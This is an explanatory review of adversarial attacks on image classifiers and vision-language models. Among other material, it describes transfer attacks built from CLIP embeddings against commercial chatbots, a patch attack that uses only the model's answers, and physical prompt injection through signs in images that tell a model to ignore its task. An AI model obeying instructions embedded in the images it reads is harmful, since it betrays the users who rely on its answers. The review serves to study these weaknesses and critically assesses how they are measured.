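Most vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. A connecting part translates these into a form usable by the language model, which writes the answer. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that developers often take the encoder from an earlier image model, so the new model inherits its weaknesses. If the encoder produces misleading numbers, the parts after it work from wrong information about the picture.

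CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with descriptions, is a common source of such encoders. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text. As Cools and colleagues describe, training adjusts both together until a picture and its caption land close to each other in a shared space. To classify a picture, CLIP computes its embedding $u$ and the embedding $v_k$ of each description on the user's list, and compares their directions:

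$$s_k = \frac{u \cdot v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

The similarity $s_k$ is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The released CLIP models multiply these similarities by about 100 and apply the usual softmax formula. If one description's similarity is 0.05 higher than another's, the odds in its favor are about 150 to 1, so CLIP can assign high confidence to a match that is only slightly better than the next one.

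Embeddings also give attackers a new target besides the score of a single label. For example, an attack can move the embedding of a dog picture towards that of a lamp picture, so that the language model describes a lamp.

### Over 90% success, by one measure

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this approach on commercial chatbots. They could not compute gradients through GPT-4o or its competitors, so they altered the pictures using three public versions of CLIP and relied on the changes to fool the chatbots too.

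At each of 300 steps, the program took a random crop of the source picture, compared its embedding with that of the target picture or a crop of it, and changed the pixels slightly to make the embeddings more similar. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. That limit is fairly large, since a change of about 1 was enough to make a classifier label a panda a "gibbon" in 2014.

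The random crops serve a similar purpose to the random positions and angles used for the toaster sticker. When the program compared whole pictures instead, it brought the embeddings closest together but fooled the chatbots least often. Li and colleagues think this was because the alteration fitted the CLIP models too closely. Using one CLIP model instead of three also cut success by 40%.

Chatbots answer in sentences, so researchers have to define what counts as a success. Li and colleagues had each chatbot describe the altered picture and the target picture. They used a language model to score how similar the two descriptions were, and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. For a stricter measure, they chose keywords for each picture by hand, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many of them the description matched. The main tests used 100 pictures.

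| Chatbot | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's title comes from the first column. It means that the descriptions usually had something in common with the target picture, which is easier to achieve than a correct description. By the half-the-keywords measure, the attack worked on somewhat more than half of the pictures for the OpenAI models. That is still a large effect compared with four earlier attacks that the team tested against GPT-4o, which reached 20% at most by the same measure, and most of which reached 6% or less.

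Claude's lower figures are hard to interpret for the same reason as the 0.7% for ViT-B/16. Claude may resist altered pictures in general, or its image encoder may be less similar to the CLIP models used to compute these particular pictures.

When Li and colleagues halved the limit on the alteration to 8 brightness steps, success by the looser measure fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4 steps it was 26%, 11% and 1%. The ability to reason at length gave no clear protection, since the figures for o1 are about the same as for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model reasons in text, after the encoder has already processed the picture.

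### The tank and the ambulance

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, published in August 2026, Zini, Addad and Kapusta had more access to the models they attacked, but the models were smaller. They altered a photograph of a military tank so that Granite-Vision, an open model, described it as an ambulance. They used only the model's own image encoder to compute the change, ignoring the language model. This saves a lot of computing, because the encoders held only 1.6% to 18% of the four models' parameters.

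The tank is a single example, on the model that turned out to be the easiest to steer. For the main test, Zini and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and paired each with another at random, so that the program might have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. A separate language model then judged whether the new description matched the target picture. With changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, about 13 steps of 255, the four models differed widely:

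| Model | Description matched the chosen target | Description no longer matched the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite-Vision | 41% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 93% |

Allowing changes four times as large raised the first column to 46% for Granite-Vision and 25% for Qwen2.5-VL, but did not improve the attack on Phi-3.5-Vision. Zini and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, which is doubtful at that size because a shift of 51 brightness steps is easy to see in most pictures.

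The second column comes from a separate, untargeted attack, which pushed the embedding away from the original rather than toward a chosen target. As with ordinary classifiers, this was much easier than a targeted attack. The test for success was also looser, because the judge only had to decide that two one-sentence descriptions differed in content, and two accurate descriptions of a busy photograph may mention different things. That alone is unlikely to explain figures this close to 100%, but the true rate of plainly wrong descriptions could be somewhat lower.

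This attack had direct access to the encoder but steered Granite-Vision less often than Li and colleagues steered GPT-4o without any access. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues counted partial resemblance as success. Their program also ran for 300 steps with random crops, while this one ran for 50 without them. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-4o is the weaker model.

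### Do newer chatbots resist better?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, tested a range of vision-language models on the same 1,948 altered pictures, with questions about the objects shown, their properties and their positions. GPT-4o was more accurate than the older GPT-4V on ordinary pictures and more robust on altered ones. But of two models in Amazon's Nova family, the smaller one did better on the altered pictures. The models did worst on questions about where objects were in relation to each other.

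A fixed set of altered pictures has the same weakness as the ready-made patches, because a newer model may do well on it only until someone computes new pictures against a more similar model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, published in October 2026, shows that attacks have kept up at least to some extent. In one example, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In another, all three describe a picture of a dog in terms of tools. Some of the examples come from the ordinary web pages that the chatbots' customers use.

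Selected examples like these prove that models from 2026 can make such errors, but not how often they do. All of the models came out before autumn 2026, so the examples don't show how the newest ones behave.

### A patch made from answers alone

The attacks on chatbots described so far spread a faint change over the whole picture. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack closer to the toaster sticker, because it changes only a few small squares. The attack needs no stand-in model and uses only the text that the attacked model returns.

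Their program divides the picture into 49 squares, blacks out each one in turn, and measures how much the model's answer changes. It puts random noise in the most sensitive square, tries many small variations, and adjusts the noise to bring the answer closer to a chosen text. If that is not enough, it continues with the next most sensitive square. It uses at most four squares, about 8% of the picture.

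The chosen text in the main tests was "Unknown", so the aim was closer to making the model fail to identify the picture than to making it report a toaster. Most of the results are similarity scores between the model's answer and the chosen text, not success rates. On four older open models, the average scores were between 0.80 and 0.88. Answers to unaltered pictures already scored 0.37 to 0.52, although they had nothing to do with "Unknown". The program also stops once the score passes 0.8, so averages just above 0.8 mainly show that it usually reached that threshold. On GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, the averages were slightly below it, at 0.76 and 0.77.

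As a control, Ai and colleagues blacked out squares without adding a computed pattern. Three models' answers stayed very close to the originals, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.93. With the pattern, similarity fell to about 0.55, so the effect came from the pattern and not from hiding part of the picture. The number of squares also mattered. With a single square, about 2% of the picture, similarity to "Unknown" reached only 0.63 to 0.68.

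They also compared their attack with an earlier patch method, listed only as "Adv. Patch". On three open models, the earlier method scored between 0.64 and 0.73, and theirs scored between 0.83 and 0.87. Older patch methods seem to have some effect on vision-language models, though less than a method designed for them.

The paper's figures for how many queries to the model the attack needs are hard to reconcile. Ai and colleagues report that it typically needs 100 to 300. But their stated settings require 49 queries to rank the squares and 200 more for each round of variations, with up to 100 rounds per square. A single round would therefore use most of the reported total. The number matters outside the laboratory because a company could easily notice a customer who submits the same picture thousands of times.

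### When the picture contains words

A typographic attack misleads a model by placing written words in the picture, and it requires no computation. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The way CLIP learns makes this mistake likely. It learns to match pictures with their captions, and a caption often repeats words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the name above a shop. Reading those words is an easy way to find the right caption, and nothing in the training requires the model to work out whether a word names the object it is written on. The embedding of the labelled apple therefore reflects both the fruit and the word. If the word pulls the embedding slightly closer to "iPod" than to "apple", the softmax turns that small difference into near-certainty.

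CLIP's answer of "iPod" is partly right, because the picture does contain that word. If the list of descriptions offers only "an apple" and "an iPod", CLIP cannot report both the object and the writing. A chatbot can describe an apple with a label on it. But chatbots also follow written instructions, and they may follow ones that appear in the picture.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues tested such attacks on ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1 and Llama 3.2. They used signs with written instructions. For example, a sign on a poster or a paper bag might tell the model to ignore its task and answer "No". They also review earlier work in which words placed in a picture changed what vision-language models reported, even after someone had printed the words and photographed them again. In some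 of that work, apparently meaningless symbols had the same effect because the models had learned accidental associations from the web.

Most of the tests ran in two computer simulations, one of a city and one of indoor rooms. Ling and colleagues wrote over 100 prompts, which were questions about the scene, requests for a plan, or requests for directions. They did not tailor the signs to particular prompts, because someone who leaves a sign in a street cannot know what a passer-by will ask a chatbot.

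GPT-4o followed the sign in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the simulation and the task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 16% to 35%. The task could matter as much as the model. In the simulated city, GPT-4o mini followed the sign in 20% of cases when answering a question, but in 95% when giving directions.

An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the word demanded on the sign. This test is loose because it would also count a reply that merely reported the sign's text, and might count an ordinary answer that happened to include "no" or "stop". The high figures probably do reflect obedience in many cases, but the test cannot distinguish it from these other replies.

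These errors also differ in kind from the apple and toaster errors. In a small preliminary test, Ling and colleagues told four chatbots that their name was Nova and asked them to count the stoplights in a picture. A sign in the picture carried an order to answer "No". All four obeyed when the order was addressed to Nova, but ignored it and counted the stoplights when it was addressed to Bob. Since their responses depended on the name, the chatbots almost certainly read the sign correctly, but mistakenly treated its words as if they came from the user.

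Better reading can make a model easier to mislead. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the text in pictures less often because it was worse at reading it. Models also followed larger signs more often. In the simulated city, when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the picture, GPT-4o followed the text in 92% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 72%. At 5%, GPT-4o still followed it in 84% of cases, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Ten volunteers rated the text at that size 4 out of 5 for legibility. At 3%, their rating fell to 2, and GPT-4o followed the text in 8% of cases.

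## Untouched photographs that classifiers get wrong

Classifiers also give absurd labels to unaltered photographs. In a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the labels jumped between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" from one picture to the next. Such examples are easier to collect than to count, because the measured error rate depends on how the photographs were chosen.

### A collection made of failures

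The alligator comes from ImageNet-A, the best-known collection of this kind. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for clear, unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet labels that are hard to confuse, so that a mistake would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They then downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with those labels.

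The researchers then filtered the photographs using two ResNet-50 networks, which labelled ten crops of each one. They threw out a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They allowed each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times, and finally picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, for example, the filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those. The whole collection has 7,500 photographs.

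A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of the ImageNet-A photographs right, and DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2%. On ordinary photographs with the same 200 labels, such networks usually get at least 90% right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who built ImageNet-A would get about 90% of its photographs right.

Distorting or mixing the training pictures raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A to 7.3% at best, and pre-training on about ten times as many photographs raised it to 11.4%. Training the network on four fifths of ImageNet-A itself left it below 2% on the remaining fifth. Changing the network's design helped more, and the largest version tested of DeiT, a transformer, reached 28%.

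ResNet-50's score means very little, because the researchers had removed every photograph it labeled correctly. DenseNet-121's score is more informative. If its mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would have labeled about 90% of the remaining photographs correctly. It labeled 2% correctly, so the two networks mostly fail on the same photographs.

But this doesn't show how often either of them fails. Two networks that fail on the same tenth of all photographs would both score 0% on a collection of their failures and 90% on an unfiltered collection. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many photographs the researchers started with, which is roughly known for the dragonflies. The two ResNet-50s failed thoroughly on about 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs, some of which were probably unclear or wrongly tagged. The 80 that ended up in ImageNet-A are about one in a thousand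 of those downloaded.

Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-O, of 2,000 photographs of things that are not on ImageNet's list of labels. They chose photographs to which ResNet-50 gave a wrong label with high confidence. They then tested whether low confidence could separate these photographs from ordinary ones, using a measure on which guessing scores 16.7%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, as expected, because they had chosen photographs that it labelled with high confidence. They did not use the large DeiT to choose the photographs, but it still scored only 24.8%, so its confidence was also a poor way to tell the two groups apart.

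### Odd poses

Some researchers chose their pictures without first checking whether a classifier would fail on them. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. A graphics program drew each object at random angles and positions against a plain background, and Inception v3 labelled the images. For the typical object, it labelled 3.09% of the images correctly. It labelled a fire truck in one unusual pose "fireboat" with 98% confidence.

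When the program drew the same objects upright and at normal distances, Inception v3 got 83% right, slightly more than on real ImageNet photographs, so the artificial pictures alone can't explain this result. The pose made the difference, and turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct label to a wrong one.

But the 3% figure doesn't measure how often classifiers fail in traffic, because Alcorn and colleagues gave every angle equal weight, so an upside-down bus counted as much as an upright one. Many of the random positions were also much farther from the camera than the normal views, and the correct labels were concentrated at close range, so some of the failures must involve small objects. Alcorn and colleagues describe many, but not all, of the misread pictures as recognisable to people. Most wrong answers also came with low confidence, typically 21%, compared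 with 41% for correct answers.

They also report that 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception v3 fooled ResNet-50 as well. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because a network that gets about 97% of random poses wrong would get about 97% of these wrong by coincidence. The more interesting result is that YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of the same poses.

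### Unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) comes closest to measuring a failure rate in real use. The researchers used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Nobody frames these pictures, and the researchers did not filter them by difficulty. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly chosen sites in the American Southwest. They trained Inception v3 on pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those ten sites on different days and on pictures from nine new sites.

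The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones, although the species were the same and about equally common overall. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites. The background therefore affects the answer even when little of it is left in the picture.

Many of these pictures are difficult for people too, because the animal is blurred, half hidden or badly lit. Biologists often look at neighbouring frames to identify it. The labels were all for animals found in the region, so a typical error was mistaking one local species for another, which is much less absurd than mistaking a banana for a toaster. Nine sites are also a small sample of places, even if each one supplied many pictures.

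Beery and colleagues illustrate the problem with three photographs of cows that they gave to Clarifai, a commercial service. The top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", at 99%, but the top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". These two photographs are often reproduced, but the camera-trap counts are much better evidence.

### An elephant in the living room

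In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) edited their photographs, but did not compute the edits to mislead a model. They pasted an elephant from one photograph into a picture of a living room, at various positions. The model was an object detector, so it could list both the elephant and the furniture. At some positions it missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair instead. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and labelled a chair as a couch.

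To see how typical this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 photographs and moved a pasted object across each in steps of 5 pixels. They compared the detector's boxes before and after, using a score that is 1 when every original box reappears in the same place with the same label. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of the positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered something the detector had found earlier. At positions where it covered none of those objects, the figure was 4.5%.

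An object can disturb a detector's detection of other objects that it does not touch, but at most positions the effect is not serious. Part of the effect may also come from the pasting, which leaves sharp edges that real photographs lack.

### Checking a strong classifier's errors one by one

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the errors that a strong classifier, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, makes on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, whereas the experiments above all looked for some kind of difficulty. The standard test accepts only one label per photograph, but roughly one photograph in five has more than one valid label, so the study used some 20,000 test photographs for which experts had already listed the acceptable labels.

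The classifier got 96.3% right, and a panel of five researchers reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes. One photograph showed an unbaked bagel, which the classifier called "bagel" and the official label called "dough". In another, the classifier labelled a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and decided that the classifier was right. In 298 of the 676 cases, or 44%, the panel judged that the classifier's answer was correct or debatable, or that the official label was at fault.

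The remaining 378 were real mistakes, and in 64% of them the classifier confused two similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object was not on the list and the classifier picked something similar, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. About 14% were closer to the errors that make headlines, because the classifier picked something that was not in the picture or looked nothing like the object.

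The panel also rated how bad each mistake was and called 40.7% of them "major", meaning that a person who knew the labels would find the answer obviously wrong. That is about 155 mistakes, or fewer than one for every 100 photographs. In one of them, the classifier labelled a sheet of cut dough "jigsaw puzzle".

The panel got similar results from a random sample of 100 apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs. Of these, 47 were acceptable answers or resulted from faulty labels, 31 were minor mistakes and 22 were major ones.

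These judgements probably favour the classifier somewhat. The panel could see the classifier's answer and confidence, which may have swayed them. They also reviewed only the photographs it seemed to get wrong, so an answer that matched a faulty label still counted as correct. The review raised the classifier's accuracy to 97.9% and could hardly have lowered it. The test photographs also resemble the training photographs, so the low rate of major mistakes may not hold for pictures from elsewhere, as the camera traps show.

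Vasudevan and colleagues then made their own collection of failures, which shows how misleading such a collection can be. They took the photographs on which the classifier made major mistakes and kept the 68 on which at least three of four strong models had made one. The 3-billion-parameter classifier scores 0 out of 68 because the set contains only photographs it got wrong. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet, get between 10 and 25 right. AlexNet is far worse on ordinary photographs, but its failures weren't used to choose the 68. The researchers warn that future models may find the set easy for the same reason. The ImageNet-fine-tuned version of Google's CoCa, which wasn't used to choose the photographs, already got 42 right.

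### Which of these tests are still hard

Models trained on very large collections of captioned pictures have largely solved ImageNet-A. OpenAI reported a score of 77% for CLIP in 2021, and Google reported 90% for CoCa in 2022, equal to the estimated human score. Some of the improvement may come from the photographs being in the training data, since they were on public websites. Other classifiers still score poorly on ImageNet-A, including the six that Hekler and colleagues tested.

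Researchers still use the camera-trap pictures to test models on unfamiliar places, for example in *WildIng* (2026). The figures for odd poses and pasted objects come from networks from 2018 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current models.

### Five-legged dogs

Newer tests look for a different kind of error. Vision-language models have learned what things usually look like, and may report the usual version of an object instead of the one in the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and people discarded the unclear results. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal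 have?"

Five leading models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered objects and 2% on the animals with an extra leg. About three quarters of all their answers matched the usual version. If anything, the 17% average overstates their accuracy, because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, where guessing gets 50%. Without those questions, it would be about 11%.

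Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 and Grok-4, and also tested small models trained specifically to point at objects and count them:

| Model | Extra legs | Chess pieces | Average of all seven tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 9% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| o3 | 1% | 43% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 44% | 20% |
| Grok-4 | 3% | 35% | 18% |
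| GPT-5 | 5% | 85% | 31% |
| Moondream-2B (trained to count) | 74% | 35% | 33% |

GPT-5 was much better at chess pieces but hardly better at legs. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model, counted most of the legs correctly, so the pictures were not too hard.

The fault here seems to arise after the image encoder, whereas in the chatbot attacks described earlier the encoder itself passed on misleading numbers. Vo and colleagues took the encoder of an open model, LLaVA-OneVision, and trained a simple program to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the encoder's output. The program was right 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for almost every animal. It did not use the information about the fifth leg that the encoder had provided. This was one small model, and larger ones may fail for other reasons.

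*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test of the same kind on newer models. The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), scored highest on the altered pictures.

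These scores are not comparable with the 17%, because the pictures are different and the models chose from four answers, so random guessing would score 25%. When the models had to supply the number themselves, the average fell only slightly, to 46.8%. The majority vote of 25 people per picture scored 97.5%, and a single person would probably do a little worse.

When an altered picture lacked a part, such as one of four legs, the models wrongly gave the usual count about two thirds of the time, but when it had an extra part, they did so 22% to 36% of the time. Errors on missing parts also matter more in practice, because objects with missing parts are far more common than animals with extra legs.

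Warning the models that some pictures were altered and asking them to count only what they saw raised the average to just 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning off. Turning it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average. They did not turn it on for the two commercial models in the test, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and did not test the GPT-6 models.

Showing a model the original picture along with the altered one does not reliably help. In a test in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered only 26.7% of the counting questions correctly when given both pictures, up from about 15% with the altered picture alone. It scored 86.3% on industrial pictures, so its accuracy varies a great deal with the subject.

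Models can learn to count legs, but the skill doesn't carry over well. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' scores rose from 0% to between 22% and 35% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals. The gains were smaller and less consistent on the other altered objects.

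## Experiments on whether people can see what the classifier sees

The toaster label is funny because it seems that no person looking at the picture could come up with it. Until 2018, hardly anyone had tested this. Researchers have since shown thousands of people pictures that fool classifiers, but the researchers disagree about what the answers mean.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers to pictures, and asked them to guess its answers. They ran eight online experiments, seven with 200 people and one with 400. The first used 48 of the abstract patterns that Nguyen and his co-authors had evolved to score high with AlexNet. Each pattern appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns. People picked AlexNet's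 label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They chose it more often than the random label for 45 of the 48 patterns.

A random alternative is often easy to rule out, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel", and most people still tended to choose the first. Next they offered all 48 labels at once. In one version they asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to guess the machine's label. They also tested television static, altered handwritten digits, 3D objects with misleading surfaces, and photographs with Karmon and colleagues' small patch in the corner. In every experiment, more than 80% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

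### Two counts of the same answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that last measure. With 48 labels and 48 patterns, a person guessing at random gets one match on average. The measure counted anyone with more than one match as agreeing with AlexNet, even if they disagreed with it on the other 46 patterns, and also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, people guessing at random would show 45% agreement. They reanalysed the data by calculating the average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label.

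| What people saw and chose from | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract pattern, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| One label, eight pictures of static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
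| Altered digit, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a corner patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D object with a misleading surface, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both sets of figures are correct. The 88% for the 48-label test should be compared with the blindfolded group's 45%, and it shows that most people agree with AlexNet to some extent. But the agreement is slight, because people chose AlexNet's label only 10% of the time, which is five times the rate for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on even half of the patterns.

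Much of the agreement also came from a few patterns. One of these, which AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 patterns, and the most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's on three quarters of the 48. Zhou and Firestone had used a more favourable statistic for the same answers. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns, against about 10% by chance.

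### Harder alternatives

Dujmović and his co-authors then ran five experiments of their own, each with 200 people. In the first, they showed ten of the 48 patterns with four labels each. When they drew the three wrong labels at random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When they picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the "volcano" pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and its other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

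Hand-picked alternatives make the test deliberately hard, and choosing them was a matter of judgement. But the network chose from the same labels and hundreds of others, and its confidence in its answer was still above 99%.

People's accuracy also depended on which pattern they saw. Nguyen's program had evolved several patterns for each label, and the network classified them all with equal confidence. People did well with the patterns that an earlier group had rated most like the label, but worse than chance with those rated least like it. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new static images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people could not match any of them to its label at a rate reliably above chance. The static in the earlier experiment was easier, perhaps because many of those images have a faint blob near the centre.

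Zhou and Firestone proposed that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target if an attack is visible, works on many networks, and fools a system that recognises objects about as well as people do. The last of the five experiments comes close to testing this, using 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People chose that label well above chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly below chance when the alternatives competed with it. This does not strictly refute the rule, because the ten networks included weak ones such as AlexNet. But it suggests that "resemblance" is too loose a word, since whether people match a pattern to its label depends on the alternatives they are given.

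### What a forced choice measures

Suppose that a person knows AlexNet's label for a share $k$ of the patterns and guesses blindly at the rest. With $n$ labels to choose from, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

For the same 48 patterns, this gives a $k$ of 48% when the alternative is a random label, 23% when it is AlexNet's second choice, and 8% when all 48 labels are available. $k$ drops so steeply because people use the list of labels to eliminate answers that don't fit the colours and shapes. If they recognised objects in the patterns, $k$ would hardly depend on the list.

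Zhou and Firestone concede much of this. They think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the pictures, and they distinguish looking *like* a thing from appearing *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier can't show that difference because it has to output a label, and people in these experiments had to choose a label too.

Zhou and Firestone did not test the toaster sticker, although they remark that it "looks quite like a toaster". If everyone had chosen "toaster" over "teapot" for it, that would have confirmed the resemblance, but it would not have shown that people see a toaster when they look at a banana beside the sticker. The closest test was of the corner patch, where participants scored 73%. Participants had help, though, because each label came with five example photographs, and they were asked what the machine had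 answered, not what the photograph showed.

Researchers can reduce the effect of guessing by letting people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button in its experiment because a lucky guess would otherwise look the same as recognition once the picture is badly degraded.

All of this applies only to alterations that people can see. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared patched photographs with clean ones. They picked out an ordinary computed patch 94.5% of the time, but a patch designed to be faint only 4.2% of the time. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggest that this may be due more to the limits of the eye than to any difference in how people and classifiers recognise objects.

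### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

People might still be sensitive to an alteration even if they could never name its target. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing people altered pictures very briefly. They first passed photographs through a filter that imitates the blur at the edge of human vision, and altered them until ten networks mistook, for example, a cat for a dog. The brightness values changed by 32 steps out of 255, which is visible but leaves a cat looking like a cat. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed a button to choose one of two labels.

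Any noise makes a briefly shown image harder to recognize, so in some trials the researchers added the noise upside down as a control. Flipping it kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks that had not been used to compute the noise, the unflipped noise succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped noise changed at most 1.5% of the answers.

People also made more mistakes with the proper version than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed these data and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.66. That is a respectable effect for psychology, but the same pictures fooled the unfamiliar networks more than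 half the time.

When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the proper noise and 8.9% with the flipped noise. They accept that the proper noise may have caused some of the extra mistakes simply by covering up useful parts of the animal.

Another part of the 2018 experiment is harder to explain that way. Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an airplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, even though hiding parts of an airplane gives them no reason to prefer "dog".

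### Small shifts without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used the same idea in their main experiments, but let people look for as long as they liked. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments, with alterations of 2 to 16 brightness steps. On average, they chose the version the networks favoured roughly 53% to 57% of the time.

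The experiments make up for each other's weaknesses. In one, the researchers asked which of two omelette pictures was more like a cat, an odd question that people may interpret in different ways. But answers for the same pair shifted when the researchers asked about a truck instead, so people were not just picking the sharper picture. In another experiment, the researchers asked the more natural question of which of two cats was more cat-like, but sharpness could have affected the answers.

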